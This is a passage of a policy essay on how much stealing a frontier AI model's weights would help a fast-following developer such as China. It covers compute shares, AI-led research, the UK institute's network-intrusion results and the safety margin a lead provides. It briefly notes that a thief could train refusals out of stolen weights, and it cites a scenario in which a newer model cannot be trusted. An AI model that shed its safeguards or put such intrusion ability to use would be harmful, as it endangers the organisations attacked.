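The leader could also slow down. In September 2026 several heads of American AI companies called for "pacing", or deliberately developing frontier models more slowly to leave time for safety work. If the leader moved at half the follower's speed, the formula would give a lag of one month after a year, and stealing a model would then save the follower very little time.

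tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, argue that today's gap can't tell anyone what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. If the derived part is large, Chinese progress would slow along with American progress, and the lag would shrink less than the formula suggests. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States can afford to slow down because it has about nine times China's compute. But he warns that China could take up much or all of the American research lead "overnight" by stealing weights or secrets, or by distilling American models.

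Espionage is on tilmanr and Schaeffer's list, which is a problem for the premise that the measured lag is the time China would need without stealing anything. If Chinese companies already benefit from stolen methods, the lag without theft is longer than seven months, and theft as a whole saves them more time than the measurements suggest.

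## What a fast follower could do with a stolen model

Seven months with a better model could help a thief a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how the thief uses it and how many chips it has to run it. The main argument that it would help little is that the thief may have too few chips.

### How many copies a thief could run

Gregory Allen made this case in a March 2025 report for CSIS. A reasoning model gives better answers when it uses more computation, and serving more users takes more computation too. Allen therefore suggested that the advantage in AI could be shifting from "a secret that one keeps", meaning the weights, to "an asset that one controls", meaning data centers, which a thief can't copy. He also thought it unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two, even with extremely aggressive export controls. If he is right, no stolen model would keep its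 value for much longer than that.

Lennart Heim, who studies AI compute, similarly argues in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that China can train a model that matches the best American one and still lack the chips to run it widely. He compares chips to production lines. A manufacturer with only a few lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many units or try many new designs. Heim thinks of AI systems as "virtual employees", whose number depends on a country's compute. On this view, stolen weights would give the thief an excellent model but not the compute to run many copies of it.

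Alex Haag's estimates for the Federal Reserve give a rough idea of how many. Haag (2025), in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, puts the American share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74% and China's at 14%. If each country ran the same model on the same fraction of its chips, China could run

$$\frac{14}{74} \approx 0.19$$

times as many copies, or about a fifth.

This is a shaky number. The data end in July 2025 and cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and Haag warns that smuggling may make China's share look too small. The bank MUFG gave shares of 75% and 15% in MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), but it cites the Federal Reserve, so this may be the same estimate rounded. Heim's chart has 77% and 12%, which would bring the thief down to between a sixth and a seventh as many copies. (His text says the United States has "roughly 10 times" China's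 compute, which doesn't match his chart.)

The one-fifth figure also compares two countries, whereas a thief steals from one company. If five American developers equally split the US's 74% share of the world's compute, each would have about 15%, roughly as much as all of China. If the Chinese government put most of the country's chips behind one stolen model, it could run nearly as many copies as the company that built it. It would have to take those chips from Chinese companies, but it might do that for a model it considered important enough.

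Theft also changes which chips are useful. According to Allen, DeepSeek tested Huawei's Ascend 910C and found it unattractive for training models, but about 60% as fast as an Nvidia H100 at running them. A thief skips the original training, so it can use chips that are poorly suited to training. Allen's sources told him that Huawei had obtained enough chip parts from TSMC to make a million 910Cs, of which about three quarters would survive assembly. The remaining chips would equal roughly 450,000 H100s for running models. China's chip shortage therefore hinders training a new model more than running a stolen one.

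### Allen's comparison with generic drugs

Allen does think theft could hurt American AI companies. He writes that one of the worst outcomes for them would be an industry that works like pharmaceuticals. The largest drug companies spend about $2.4 billion over 10 to 15 years on a typical new drug. Once the patent runs out, generic manufacturers can sell the same drug far more cheaply because they didn't pay for the research. Drug companies invest anyway because a patent gives them 20 years of exclusive sales. Allen worries that AI could have the same high research costs and cheap copying without an effective patent.

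Allen doubts that courts would help. When the American chipmaker Micron accused a Chinese company, Fujian Jinhua, of stealing trade secrets, Jinhua sued Micron for patent infringement in China, and a court there barred Micron from selling 26 products. He also lists thefts from technology companies, including a 2022 break-in at Nvidia and the case of a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged with economic espionage over AI secrets.

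The comparison with drugs has limits. A generic manufacturer can make pills cheaply, but a copied model needs expensive chips for every answer. A model is also out of date within a year or so, while a drug can sell for decades. This shorter life makes theft worse for the company that trained the model, because it has only months to earn back its costs. A thief that takes the model at launch and sells access to it competes with the company during those months.

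### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, expected theft before DeepSeek became famous. His early 2025 piece *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* argued that DeepSeek's success should barely change forecasts for a world in which very powerful AI comes soon. He reasoned that if China was going to steal the key models anyway, its ability to build them itself mattered less. He also expected the United States to steal Chinese companies' weights if those companies were ahead and kept them private.

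Greenblatt considers three stages of AI capability. The first is AI that speeds up AI research labor tenfold. He expects companies to guard such a model poorly, so a state that wants it can steal it easily, though governments may not yet see how much it matters. The second is AI that outperforms top human experts. He expects security to be somewhat better by then, but governments to be more interested, and he thinks the model probably gets stolen. He expects security to hold only at the third stage, when AI is far beyond human ability, partly because AI systems will have helped to improve security.

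Greenblatt thinks compute would be the most important difference between the two countries after such thefts, because the AI systems themselves can speed up both adaptation and use. He and Allen agree about chips but draw different conclusions about security. Greenblatt wants high security, along with export controls on the chips that run models as well as those that train them.

He partly accepts the argument from DeepSeek, conceding that a more competitive Chinese industry makes security look "somewhat less appealing" and harder to defend politically. But that industry would also need less time to adapt a stolen model. To get more out of their chips, DeepSeek's engineers wrote instructions at a lower level than Nvidia's usual programming tools, which few AI researchers ever do. A thief moving a stolen American model onto Huawei's chips would need engineers like these, because even Huawei's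 own staff have called its software difficult and unstable.

### What weights give that answers do not

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the whole model at once, including skills that nobody thought to ask about. A company that distills a rival's model has to collect the model's skills gradually from its answers, pay for those answers, and risk losing its account with the rival.

The thief can also distill the model better than a customer could, because it has access to the model's internals. This would help it make a smaller model that keeps much of the original's ability but needs fewer chips, which partly makes up for the thief's shortage of compute.

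Weights are also a starting point for further training. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 using only about a twentieth of the chip time it had needed to train V3. A developer that is good at this later stage but short of chips for the earlier one would gain a lot from somebody else's base model. DeepSeek in 2025 fitted that description fairly well.

### Three uses of a stolen copy

How long the benefit lasts depends on which of these things the thief does. The developer in the earlier example is seven months behind, steals a model on the day the leader finishes it, and gets it running immediately.

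If the developer merely uses the copy, its advantage is gone after seven months, when its own researchers have built an equal.

If the copy also makes its research 25% faster, those researchers get through 8.75 months' worth of work in seven months. Without the theft they would have done seven. The difference is

$$0.25 \times 7 = 1.75 \text{ months}$$

and it doesn't disappear when the stolen model becomes obsolete. From the seventh month on, the developer would have had an equally good model, and the same faster research, even without stealing. The gap stops growing then, but nothing closes it.

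If the developer can train the stolen copy further, and improve it as fast as the leader improves the original, the developer stays seven months ahead of where it would have been without the theft.

| Use of the copy | Head start at the theft | After 4 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merely used | 7 months | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Speeds up research by 25% | 7 months | 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
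| Trained further at the leader's pace | 7 months | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The third case would be hard for a thief to achieve. Chinese developers have kept pace with American ones from several months behind, where progress is easier. A thief that suddenly had the leader's model would have to find the next improvements itself, probably with less compute. It would come much closer to the third case if it also stole the algorithmic secrets. The real result probably lies between the second and third cases, and is nearer the third for a developer as capable as DeepSeek than for one that can only run the stolen model.

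The premise that a head start of a few months is worth little therefore applies best to the first use. Even there, whether it holds depends on what the model can do in those months.

### Seven months in hacking

The most striking evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks and lets AI models try to break into them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over one of these, a small network with weak defenses. The newest network, Zero Energy, is much harder because it has stronger security controls and its designers left no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

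Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, seven months after it reported the April result. At that point, a developer whose models were seven months behind at hacking would have had one that could take over a weakly defended network. With a stolen copy of GPT-6.2 Astra, the developer could have taken over a well-defended one.

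A shortage of chips would hardly limit the thief's attacks on companies. At $168 each, a thousand such attacks would cost $168,000 in model usage. A thief that could run only a fifth as many copies of the model as the United States would be at a serious disadvantage in using AI across its economy, but it could still break into a few hundred companies.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and notes that the results therefore don't reflect how the models perform in public use. But they may reflect fairly well the capabilities a thief would get. Some safeguards run on the company's servers, so they wouldn't apply to a thief who had only the weights, and the thief could train the model to stop refusing requests.

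Better reasons for caution about the result are that nobody was actively defending the network and that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The jump from never succeeding to always succeeding was also measured on only one network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a smaller but still large improvement at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the hardest, "elite" challenges.

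Defenders can also use the months before a follower has a similar model. If the company releases its model, or gives it to security teams early, they can find and repair many of the holes in that time. Theft shortens it, and theft of an internal model could eliminate it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) made a related point in *AI #197* after American agencies issued a statement on advances in codebreaking. He thinks AI will gain abilities that nobody planned for, and that some of them might have "rather terrifying consequences", especially if closed American models did not have a large lead.

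### Seven months in AI research

In the table, the second use of a stolen model is to speed up research by an assumed 25%. That number is made up, but Anthropic has published some figures that help to judge it.

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed a way to track how much of its AI research is done by its model, Claude. It took about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude study how they were done, and had a separate Claude model rate each kind of work from no AI involvement to full autonomy. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D"), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that Claude led about 26% of the work in August, compared with less than 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. None of the work was fully autonomous.

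So most of that change took six months, less than the average Chinese lag. A thief that stole Anthropic's best model in August could have gotten a model that led a quarter of this work, when its own models were perhaps closer to the February level. However, Claude models did the rating, and the share also depends on the tools and working habits that Anthropic has built around Claude, which don't come with the weights.

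AI can lead 26% of the work without making research 26% faster. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That compares research with AI to research without it. A Chinese developer already has decent models of its own, so a stolen one would add less. Running fewer copies and fewer experiments would reduce the gain further, so a 25% speedup may be a generous estimate for a theft in 2026.

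It may not stay generous. The lasting gain is the extra speed multiplied by the lag, so a stolen model that doubled the thief's speed would put it permanently seven months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, as in the third row of the table. If the model tripled that speed, the gain would be 14 months, twice the lag. The premise that a few months matter little gets weaker as models do more of the research, even if Chinese developers stay as close behind as they are now.

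### The leader's time for caution

Theft can also do harm by reducing the time the leader can spend on safety. A company that is seven months ahead could stop for up to seven months to test a dangerous model, or to work out how to control it, and still be first. If a theft moves the follower forward by four months, as in the first example, the leader could stop for only three months before being overtaken.

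In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, a blog post from December 2026, Harjas argues that a stolen "superhuman automated researcher" would leave American companies with "no lead to burn on safety and alignment". He thinks these companies should not push the frontier at all until they can withstand attacks by a state, and points out that in July a security startup, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in 2024, before DeepSeek's breakthrough, that none of America's investment would matter if China could steal the weights. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he describes a finished AI model as just a large file on a computer.

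In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, Chinese spies steal the weights of a model, Agent-2, from a fictional American company in early 2027. China has far fewer chips, so it doesn't take the lead after the theft, but it stays close. When the American company later finds signs that a newer model can't be trusted, the people in charge have to decide whether to slow down with a rival only months behind. The scenario is an illustration, not evidence that events would go this way, but it shows how a theft could matter even if the thief never takes the lead.

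If this argument is right, DeepSeek's speed is a reason to worry more about theft. Losing four months would hardly limit a careful company with a three-year lead, but it would erase more than half of a seven-month lead.

The argument assumes that the leader would use its lead to be more cautious. But the leader's closest rivals are usually other American companies, and it may not dare to stop for even a month while they continue. The lead over China gives it time for safety only if the American companies slow down together, as several of their chief executives proposed in September 2026. Without such an agreement, theft takes away time that the leader would probably have spent building the next model.
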